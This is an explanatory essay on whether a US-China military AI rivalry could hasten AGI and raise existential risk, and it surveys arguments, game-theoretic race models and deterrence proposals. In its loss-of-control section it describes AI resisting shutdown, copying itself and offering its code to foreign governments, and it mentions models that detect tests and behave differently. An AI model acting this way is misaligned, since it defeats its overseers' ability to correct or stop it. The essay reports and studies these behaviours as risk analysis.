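# Whether military competition over AI could speed a race to artificial general intelligence and raise existential risk

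## The claim and its five links

An artificial intelligence (AI) arms race is a competition between states to build and field better military AI than their rivals. The main competitors are the United States and China. Some researchers argue that this competition could turn into a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. They argue that racing states would not leave enough time to make AGI safe, and that the result at worst would be human extinction. Critics reply that companies are already racing to build AGI for commercial reasons, and that armed forces merely buy the product.

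### Terms

Military AI is AI that armed forces or intelligence services use. It includes autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without a human stepping in. One example is a drone that circles over a battlefield until it detects an enemy radar, then dives on it. Military AI also includes much ordinary software, such as programs that sort satellite images, draft plans or look for weaknesses in an enemy's networks.

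Much depends on how general the software is. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review for policymakers, distinguishes narrow AI, which performs one task or a few similar ones (such as playing chess), from general-purpose AI, which performs many. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are general-purpose because one model can write code, translate an intercepted message and summarise a report.

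AGI lies further along the same scale. A single system could argue a legal case, design a bridge and manage a software project as well as people who do those things for a living. There is no agreed threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) collects several rival definitions, one of which requires only that AI do most human jobs as well as a typical person. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets the threshold at the level of the most competent humans. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Daniela Amodei, the president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some current models are already a kind of AGI. The vagueness matters because a defence ministry can say it wants AGI whether it wants the best model on the market or a machine that can outthink every rival.

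Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at almost all cognitive tasks. A system that did a century's worth of research in a few years would qualify.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Harvard International Review's *A Race to Extinction* gives an example of failure in which developers train a machine to pick strawberries, but it learns to pick the nearest red object, so in a new field it picks red peppers too. Loss of control is worse, because people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, for instance when copies are running on computers that nobody can find or shut down. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, such as from an engineered pandemic that killed everyone, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as under a worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

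Three more terms come from the study of international relations. In an arms race, rivals build up arms unusually fast in response to each other, as Britain and Germany did with battleships before 1914. Many arms races stem from a security dilemma, in which one state takes a step for its own safety and its rival feels less safe and responds in kind. Missile defences are a standard example, because defending one country's cities weakens the other country's ability to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. A state that could find and destroy all of an enemy's nuclear submarines and missile launchers at once might have one.

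"Time for safety" means both the years left before AGI in which researchers can work on alignment and the weeks developers spend testing each model before use. A race could shorten either one alone. Estimates of the years left vary widely. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts put a 50% chance on AI outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. In November 2026, Croxton (2026) reported in *'I was seriously wrong'* that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027. If the survey's date is right, a race that brings AGI forward by two years uses up about a tenth of the remaining time. If 2027 is right, a race can take away very little of the time left before AGI, so the weeks of testing matter more.

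### The chain

With these terms the claim comes down to five links.

1. Rivalry: states compete over military AI.
2. Demand: the competition makes them want AGI.
3. Speed: their demand brings AGI sooner.
4. Time: less time remains for safety.
5. Risk: existential risk rises.

Any link can hold while the next one fails. Armies may compete hard over drones while their governments take no interest in AGI, or a government may badly want AGI but spend its money in ways that don't bring it any sooner. A link can also hold only weakly. If rivalry adds a little to state demand, and state demand accounts for a small part of progress, then the effect on existential risk is small even though every link holds.

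A 2023 article in Harvard International Review made nearly the whole argument. It argued that great powers believe they are in a race, that this belief speeds up AI development, and that faster development leaves less time to learn how to align AI. The article's account of what AI can do is long out of date, but the reasoning does not depend on it.

Earlier writing had treated the two races separately. *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?* (Conn, 2017) explained that the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 that AI researchers drew up in 2017, include one principle against an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and another about racing to create AI. But Roman Yampolskiy, a researcher quoted in the article, went straight from an arms race in AI weapons to existential catastrophe, skipping the steps in between, which are the ones that need evidence.

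### From weapons to AGI

It is not obvious why a state that competes over weapons should come to want AGI. There are four ways it could happen.

The most obvious link is that general-purpose models prove useful in war. If armed forces used only narrow systems, such as a missile seeker that recognises tanks, they could compete for decades without needing AGI. But improving a general-purpose model tends to improve everything it does, including coding, intelligence analysis and planning. An armed force that relies on such models will want the most capable one, and will want to replace it when a better one is built.

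The US military already has these models. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Pentagon awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. According to *US AI arms race* (2026), the US Air Force told contractors in July 2026 to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems, and the Pentagon changed course about a month later. The order would make little sense unless some contractors had put the products there. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 Pentagon memorandum that calls for systems whose components the military can replace "at commercial velocity". But a military that keeps pace with the market is following the frontier, not necessarily advancing it.

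States have a stronger motive to race if they believe that winning would bring a decisive strategic advantage. Some writers hold that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, and Rendall and colleagues argue that this possibility alone risks an intense security dilemma and arms race. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reflected this belief when it recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

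Patell and Guest consider it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, because the leading state would have to push the expected damage from retaliation below an unacceptable level, which requires several demanding technical conditions to hold at once. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, adds that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, military strength or influence at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might fail. These doubts weaken the case for racing more than they weaken the prediction that states will race, since leaders act on what they believe.

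This route barely involves weapons, though, because a government that had never bought an autonomous drone could still fear a rival's AGI. If fear of domination drives the race, limits on autonomous weapons would do little to stop it.

Governments that would rather not race may do so anyway if they cannot check on each other. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), states may be unwilling to limit their own AI without trust that others will do the same. Rendall and colleagues point out that an inspector can count planes or missiles, but estimates of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. This difficulty may not be permanent. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that many of the ideal technical methods do not exist yet, but that physical inspections of data centres can often stand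 in for them. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) have since explored how far the United States and China could cooperate on such checks in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*.

Even with inspection, states would still fear what a rival might do later. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a promise not to exploit AGI is hard to believe. The state may be far stronger than it was when it made the promise, so penalties that once seemed large may look trivial. Its leaders, or their aims, may also have changed. Rivals can misread private work as well. Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, as an extension of American state power. A company with no military purpose could similarly provoke a military response.

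The remaining route is diplomatic. If states fail to agree on limits for autonomous weapons, that failure and the habits that go with it may carry over into any later talks about AGI.

### Aguirre's argument

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, set out this last argument at length in 2020. Aguirre was writing for people who worried about existential risk but thought autonomous weapons a side issue. The reply was that governing such weapons is a rehearsal for governing AGI, because the two problems share so much:

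- A race is both natural and dangerous in each case.
- Armed forces will inevitably take part in autonomous weapons, and may take part in AGI.
- National governments will inevitably take part in the weapons, and probably in AGI.
- Both are likely to involve secrecy, and knowledge that is dangerous to spread.
- Both raise serious questions of ethics and responsibility.
- Unpredictable behaviour and loss of control are central to both.
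- Early versions are dangerous because they work badly, later ones because they work well.

Aguirre described arms races as easy to lose and hard to win. A state loses if it fails to compete, but it also loses if competing leaves both sides in greater danger. Aguirre thought this second outcome was likely for autonomous weapons and for AGI, as it had been for nuclear weapons. Avoiding both kinds of loss requires an agreement that includes the militaries, and the institutions for reaching one have to be built. Civilian forums get little practice at negotiating such agreements because they tend to leave out military questions to make agreement easier. Autonomous weapons looked like the best place to begin because the public disliked them, most AI researchers opposed an arms race in them, and no strong lobby was pushing for them.

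Aguirre had two further concerns that do not depend on AGI. Cheap drones that hunt people could become weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous weapons in general could make wars easier to start and harder to contain.

If the weapons are the easy case, the results so far are poor. On 21 November 2026 the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended a conference in Geneva without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a few can block the rest. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms and Russia considered existing law sufficient, while campaigners counted 98 states as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*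 (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia would not accept even the word "negotiate" in the final report. A group of government experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will decide afterwards whether it will be binding.

The failure does not necessarily make agreement on AGI harder. If the major military powers generally dislike binding limits, both sets of talks would deadlock without either one causing the other. The United States and China also cooperated to some extent that same autumn. Wu (2026) reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* that they agreed in September to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to the US government, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions that involve AI.

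Neither side has explained how the November pledge will work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A reader of Aguirre's essay had pointed out the underlying problem six years earlier, which is that requiring a human in the loop changes little if that person sits in an office and presses "confirm" every time without understanding the machine's reasons.

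### The commercial explanation

The same reader had a more basic objection. The reader saw a more than 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AGI would come out of attempts to automate science and engineering or to sell profitable services, and doubted that treaties about warfare were the right tool for that. Aguirre largely conceded the point, saying that AGI might well develop in the private sector, with governments and armed forces secondary, and that agreements on weapons would then matter less as a precedent. But Aguirre argued that nobody knew, so it made sense to plan for more than one future.

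This concession contains the main rival to the whole claim, which is that companies pursue AGI for profit and prestige and compete mainly with each other, while armed forces buy the result as they buy other commercial technology. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunt version of this view, that the existing race to AGI is "between predominantly US-headquartered companies". Patell and Guest likewise judge that in the United States, companies currently seem to have the strongest motivation and ability to build powerful AI.

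The spending figures support the same conclusion. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* puts the Pentagon's 2024 AI budget request at $1.8 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. A yearly request and a running total are not strictly comparable, and the request leaves out AI spending that is secret or budgeted under other headings. Still, the gap is wide, and Transformer puts American companies' spending on data centres in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

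Some critics go further and argue that companies promote the idea of a national race because it brings them contracts and lighter regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race narrative "a critical asset for US AI firms". Transformer recounts that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an AGI Manhattan Project, and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. But a company can profit from a race that is also real, and Transformer grants that some who tell the story of a race believe it.

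Commercial competition and state rivalry can also work together. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the dangers of talking about a race from those of running one, and lists cutting corners on safety and governance among the risks. If companies were responsible for all the acceleration, and governments declined to regulate them for fear of falling behind, there would be almost no military demand for AGI. Rivalry would still shorten the time for safety, even with two of the claim's five links missing.

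### What would count as evidence

| Link | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Governments expand military AI, or loosen rules on its use, after a rival does | Spending follows domestic politics or current wars, whatever the rival does |
| Demand | Orders, plans or budgets name AGI, or pay for training the most advanced models, on military grounds | Armed forces buy finished models and ask mainly for reliability, security or low cost |
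| Speed | State money, chips, electricity or permits let developers train stronger models earlier | Private investors would have paid for the same models anyway, or secrecy and military work slow general research |
| Time | Developers cut testing, or governments drop safety rules, because a rival is close | Developers hold models back for safety while rivals are close, or rival states adopt common tests |
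| Risk | Alignment proves hard, and extra time reduces failures | Alignment proves easy, extra time goes to waste, or delay hands the lead to someone less careful |

Evidence for some of these links is much easier to collect than for others. Orders and budgets are often public, so they provide evidence of rivalry and demand, except in secret programmes. Speed is the hardest link to test because it requires a comparison with a world in which the rivalry never happened. A long list of military contracts proves that armed forces use AI, but not that AGI will come even a year sooner because of them.

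When a company spends less time on safety tests and blames competition with China, the explanation may be true, but a company trying to beat a domestic competitor would have reason to say the same thing. How companies act when China falls behind is better evidence than the reasons they give.

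## Arguments for and against racing to AGI

Strategists and philosophers have tried to determine whether a state competing for military power has good reason to want AGI before its rivals, reasoning from assumptions about what AGI could do and what states want. Their arguments can show how much a policy of racing assumes, but not what governments will do, since leaders sometimes act against their own interests.

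### The case for racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) first reconstructs the view it opposes. It defines a state as racing if its AI policy aims mainly at reaching AGI before anyone else, so that it refuses rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. The case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it while rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gains that advantage, and that some rival is already racing or will start.

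If all of this is true, racing looks hard to avoid. A state could win supremacy by racing if its rival held back, and would have to race or submit if its rival raced. The two would be in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that racing could make AI safer. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader can "cash in" part of it to work on alignment. If the United States were a year ahead of China when an intelligence explosion began, with AI systems building successively better AI systems, it could stop for six months, put its researchers and computers to work on alignment, and still be ahead when it resumed. Without a lead, the same pause would let China overtake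 it. Aschenbrenner also expected the leader to be strong enough to set up an international safety regime.

The way alignment research works lends this some support. Researchers need to study advanced models, and they hope to use them to do some of the research. If they cannot make much progress without such models, slowing AI down would slow alignment research too.

But a lead improves safety only if the leader can keep it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which AI companies had generally reached the second or third level, while only the fifth keeps out a determined and well-equipped state. A rival that steals the leader's best model erases most of the lead if it has the skill and computers to use the model.

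The leader also has to be willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has declared that it wants "global AI dominance" and shown little concern for alignment. Racing may itself make stopping harder. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe as long as its most capable system stays within the range it knows how to handle. Tests can show that the next system will fall outside that range, but this only helps a developer that is able to wait. If racing doubles the pace of progress, researchers also have half as long to learn from each generation of models before something more dangerous replaces it. Aschenbrenner's plan requires a government to spend years treating every delay as a danger, then to order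 a long delay just when progress is fastest. A government could do this, but after years of racing it would have had little practice at slowing down.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in 2024 for a coalition of democracies that would use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". He hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. The argument is strongest when it compares the two possible winners. A dictatorship with superintelligence might watch and coerce its people so thoroughly that nobody could ever overthrow it, and democracies might reasonably accept some risk to prevent that.

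Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, reply that victory could destroy what the coalition set out to protect. The company, project leader or officials in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreigners, which would make a coup far easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, and a superintelligence would also have to be able to refuse its operators. Designing one that could would take political and legal work as well as engineering, and a project that had to move fast and in secret would leave little room for that work.

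### Whether speed would steady relations

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) collects papers by experts who disagree about the speed of AGI development. RAND, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned the papers. Sarah Kreps argues that a long wait for AGI is more dangerous than AGI itself. During the wait, governments cannot tell what their rivals have or what they would do with it, so they assume the worst. Kreps compares this with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union misread each other through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

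On this view, a quicker transition to AGI would leave less time for mistakes. AGI might then help governments avoid further mistakes, for instance by simulating how a rival would react to a blockade or how sanctions would affect each economy. If rivals used similar simulations, they might come to expect the same consequences from a given move, even if they wanted different things.

Kreps's argument depends on governments being able to follow each other's progress through published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs. Kreps also admits that a state may suffer if it is open about its progress and its rival is not. A race makes this worse, because a state trying to win has more to hide. The crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba also fit the argument poorly, because they all came after the atomic bomb had arrived. Finally, Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away.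 If superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027, racing would shorten the wait only a little.

Miles Brundage takes the opposite view in the same volume, arguing that speed makes the competition dangerous because developers who want to be first cut corners. He notes that companies' reports on new models described outside testing lasting days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Better testing methods might explain some of the difference. But if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release, and he saw no sign of that.

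Governments also need time. The superpowers took years to work out the ideas and diplomacy that made the Cold War less dangerous, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. Brundage expects AI to change the strategic situation within weeks or months, so leaders could face a crisis before they had agreed on how to manage one. Brundage's argument is stronger than Kreps's, because rivals would also need time to build the shared simulations and open reporting that Kreps hopes for.

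### Three dangers

Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race between the United States and China. A rival may overtake the state that started it, the race may lead to war, and people may lose control of AI altogether.

At most one side can win a race to superintelligence, and it might not be the United States. If China is not yet racing, an American push to build superintelligence could lead China to start, and the United States could then lose a race it didn't need to run.

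Military AI could lead to war in several ways. Faster progress would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a weaker nuclear power might be tempted to let machines decide whether to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Brundage describes a "flash war" in which automated forces react to each other and escalate before anyone can step in, by analogy with the stock market's flash crash of 2010.

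AI capabilities are hard to measure, so two states may each conclude that they would win a confrontation, and one may enter it without knowing that the other has already broken into its networks. Taiwan is also a source of tension because it makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips, and China and the United States might fight over it for other reasons.

### From haste to loss of control

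Losing control of AI has no close precedent, so the argument that it could happen must be made step by step. Rendall and colleagues start from the fact that developers can build AGI faster and more easily if they ignore safety. In a race, each side moves people and money from alignment to making its models more capable, and loosens its restraints.

A state that wants to win the race keeps its methods and failures secret, so outside researchers cannot look for faults and the public cannot object to the risks. Each side must also guess how careful the other is.

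A race makes it much harder for rivals to cooperate on safety, and that cooperation might have made up for the haste. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because Americans were safer if Soviet weapons were secure. Similarly, American and Chinese researchers could share alignment methods, since no state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence. A race also means that several projects run at once under people who disagree about what is safe, and the least cautious of them may decide the outcome for everyone.

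A developer may already have a dangerous system without knowing it. Reinforcement learning, a central training method, rewards a system for what it does, but many different goals can lead to the same behaviour. A system that aims to help its users and one that aims to score well on tests look alike until circumstances change. Current models can often detect tests, and they sometimes behave differently as a result. Finding such problems takes time that racing developers do not have.

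Officials may race to AGI even if they know the risk. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that a government might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it will lose control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not. If the US government considers defeat as bad as human extinction, it will build the superintelligence because it sees losing control as the less likely of the two disasters.

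The last step is that nobody can stop the system. Whatever goal a superintelligence had, it could achieve more with more power and less if it were switched off. It could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to leave it running. It could also exploit the rivalry that produced it. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests it could send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world.

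The evidence for these steps is uneven. Current models already break rules and recognise when they are being tested, but nobody has yet encountered a system that people could not stop. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The risk added by a race also depends on how hard alignment is. Haste matters most if developers could solve alignment with a few more months or years of work. It makes little difference if alignment is easy enough to solve in a hurry or impossible even for careful developers.

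### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage. They also grant that states are rational, put their own survival first and understand what superintelligence could do. They argue that anyone who believes all this should not want to race. They name the resulting trap after the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

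War follows from the two assumptions together. If China understands that an American project will soon leave it at America's mercy, it has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The United States could escape this in only three ways:

- China might not realise what superintelligence means. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race against it.
- The United States might keep the project secret. But it would need data centres, electricity, chips and researchers on a scale that China could hardly miss, and spies got important information out of even the original Manhattan Project.
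- China might expect to win. But then the race must be close, and Aschenbrenner's lead, which was supposed to pay for safety, does not exist.

Good security does not solve the problem either, because China will keep up if it can steal American research and may attack if it cannot.

The assumption that AGI would give one state a decisive advantage is enough to imply a risk of losing control of it. Such an advantage probably requires AI to improve very suddenly, because gradual progress would let other states catch up. Sudden improvement would also make control hardest, because methods that worked on one system might fail on a far stronger one, and there would be hardly any time to invent new ones. The same assumption implies a risk that power becomes concentrated at home, because people who control a system that can defeat every foreign army can also use it to defeat their own country's army.

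The trap argument applies only to governments that share these assumptions. A government might instead expect AGI to bring a large but not decisive advantage, as a lead in computing or aircraft has done, and compete for that. Katzke and Futerman distinguish a race to superintelligence from the effort to keep a general technological lead, which they saw as the dominant American aim in 2024. Their argument does not count against competing for such a lead, though that competition could still bring AGI closer.

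Even a state that sees the dangers might race if it expected its rival to. How strong a reason this is depends on how the state ranks the possible outcomes. Both pairs of philosophers give these outcomes illustrative values.

| View | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after counting the dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
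| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, after also doubting a decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Katzke and Futerman call their version a trust dilemma, because each state prefers to hold back as long as it trusts the other to do the same. If p is the chance that the rival races, then on their values holding back is worth 10(1 − p) on average and racing is worth 2(1 − p) + p. A state should therefore hold back unless it puts p above 8/9, or about 89%, which requires very little trust. But in their example of the 10% risk, the United States would hold back only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10%. The trust required depends heavily on the values, and nobody knows the right ones.

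Even after both adjustments, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's figures imply that a state that races loses nothing if its rival holds back and gains something if its rival races. Their case for restraint therefore depends on the further claims that holding back makes a rival less likely to race and that cooperation brings benefits of its own. They also suggest that extinction may be much worse than domination by a rival, which would further lower the value of a race between two states.

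Advocates and critics of racing to AGI disagree mainly about what a state would gain by winning alone. Advocates value that outcome more than mutual restraint. Katzke and Futerman value it far less, because the winner would still have to avoid a war, control the system and preserve its own constitution.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear a rival's superintelligence, but they expect states to respond with sabotage. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival close to superintelligence would disrupt the project, first with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. Because states would expect this response, none would try to build superintelligence.

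Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain how states might make such threats less dangerous. Rivals would tell each other which work they would attack, above all research that AI systems carry out without humans. They would start with small disruptions to show resolve, and inspections would eventually supplement spying. The two compare the approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Unlike nuclear deterrence, it means acting before the rival has the weapon and does not depend on retaliation.

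If this worked, rivalry between states would delay AGI, reversing the third link of the chain. The delay would give researchers more time to work on alignment, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that states might meanwhile train their best systems to outmanoeuvre and police rivals, which could encourage those systems to seek power.

Whether sabotage would work is uncertain. In its favour, Hendrycks and Khoja note that the most advanced AI needs data centres too large and hot to put underground easily, that security at most laboratories is lax, and that the supply of the best chips is easy to disrupt. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that cyberattacks have rarely done severe damage to a chosen target, even in wars between states that are good at them. A well-defended project might use AI to repair its own software, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. Better chips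 and algorithms should also eventually make giant data centres unnecessary, so sabotage could delay AI but not stop it permanently.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND have questioned whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. As Hendrycks and Khoja report the objection, a state that halts its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well carry on. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that preparing for attack is expensive and slows research, and that a state reveals its intentions if it fortifies its data centres and refuses to talk. Their reply gives reason to expect delay, but a determined state might still continue.

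Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that AI systems might go from doing their own research to superintelligence in days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put this at months to years.

It is also unclear whether a nuclear power would strike another's data centres. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over a seemingly harmless activity. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a strike would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way. In the RAND volume, Karl Mueller suggests that China might not want to attack, because it could let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it needed and try to make better use of it. Mueller also doubts that the threat of nuclear retaliation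 would deter minor or deniable sabotage, which makes cyberattacks more likely than missile strikes.

Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts personal probabilities on the argument, with the United States in the lead:

- a 70% chance that China comes to expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone has superintelligence;
- if so, a 60% chance that China carries out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months;
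- if so, a 60% chance that the United States backs down to avoid a world war.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that deterrence by sabotage works. They also imply about a 17% chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The estimates are one analyst's guesses, but anyone who finds them plausible has reason to worry about the policy, because it would be about two-thirds as likely to lead to a dangerous confrontation as to a slowdown.

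The proposal also conflicts with other safety measures. Delaney lists steps that would make sabotage less likely to lead to war, such as building data centres far from cities and giving them less than the highest level of cybersecurity. But a foreign state that can break into a project to damage it can also steal from it. Brundage wants the United States and China to agree on strong minimum security for the most capable projects, so that terrorists and reckless states cannot steal from them.

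### Whether superintelligence would defeat nuclear deterrence

Racing and sabotage both make the most sense if the first state with superintelligence could dominate all the others. James Fearon, a political scientist, doubts that it could dominate a state with nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7% of the US population and a tiny economy, yet the United States cannot safely invade it or make it give up its weapons. North Korea is protected by its ability to destroy some cities after being attacked. It would keep that protection even if AGI made the attacker's economy many times larger.

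To escape nuclear retaliation, an attacker would need either to destroy every enemy nuclear weapon in a first strike or to stop every one that the enemy launched. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at nearly the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and the attacker could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender could make it harder still by using decoys or by choosing its movements at random, which no amount of intelligence can predict. Even a perfect missile shield would leave other routes open, such as bombs smuggled into cities or carried by underwater drones. Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, appears to be partly a response to American missile defences.

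Fearon is less reassuring about the period when defenders are adapting. A sudden improvement in first-strike weapons could start a costly nuclear arms race, or make leaders quicker to fire in a crisis for fear of losing their weapons. Fearon's confidence also depends on assuming limits to what a superintelligence could do. Fearon concedes that there might be no defence if it could control the minds of a country's leaders. Rendall and colleagues regard such limits as guesswork. They suggest that people speculating about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

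That objection does little to help the case for racing. If a superintelligence is so far beyond human understanding that nobody can say what would stop it, nobody can be confident of controlling it either. Fearon makes the related point that if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, people could not safely trust even their own government with it.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on the history of general-purpose technologies, which suggests that states are unlikely to turn AI quickly into military dominance. A state may also need to be many generations of models ahead, rather than just one. Even if AI has designed the weapons, factories, training and supply all take time.

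Even if Fearon is right, a rival's fear of a disarming first strike could provoke an attack, as Mueller stresses. Fearon's argument also does not address loss of control over AI. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own and threaten security, and nuclear weapons are of little use against a system that has copied itself onto computers in the country that owns the weapons.

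Fearon thinks AGI could matter in limited wars. Better targeting might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, and a state that could break into enemy networks while securing its own might gain a large but brief advantage. Armed forces prepare for such wars all the time, so they have reason enough to want better AI models, even though neither advantage would amount to world domination.

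## Formal models of a race and its effect on safety

How much caution a developer gives up in a race depends largely on how close its rivals are and how much it minds losing to them. Game theory can combine these factors in one model. The modeller chooses the players, their options and how much they value each outcome, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. The results are only as reliable as these assumptions, which therefore deserve most of the attention.

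### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model

Much of the later work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, a paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013). In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, reflecting its skill and resources, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

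In a model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 does not mind who wins. For a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" implies an enmity above 1, which the model leaves out.

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. Capability and safety have the same units, so a lead of 0.2 is worth as much as the speed a team gains by lowering its safety by 0.2. If the leader chooses s, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and would then expect a payoff of about s − Δ. If the second team accepts defeat, it expects s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and that success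 is worth 1 − e to the loser. Overtaking does not pay as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing its place, so it chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e).

This agrees with the formula in the paper, which explains it in one sentence. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) also derive the formula as a special case of a more general model.

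With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 0.8. At that enmity, the second team gets nothing from a rival's success and would take any chance of winning, so the leader must cut its precautions until the second team could not overtake it even by taking none. If enmity falls to 0.5, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4, which lowers the probability of disaster to 0.6. At an enmity of 0.2, the leader can be completely safe, and the probability of disaster is 0.

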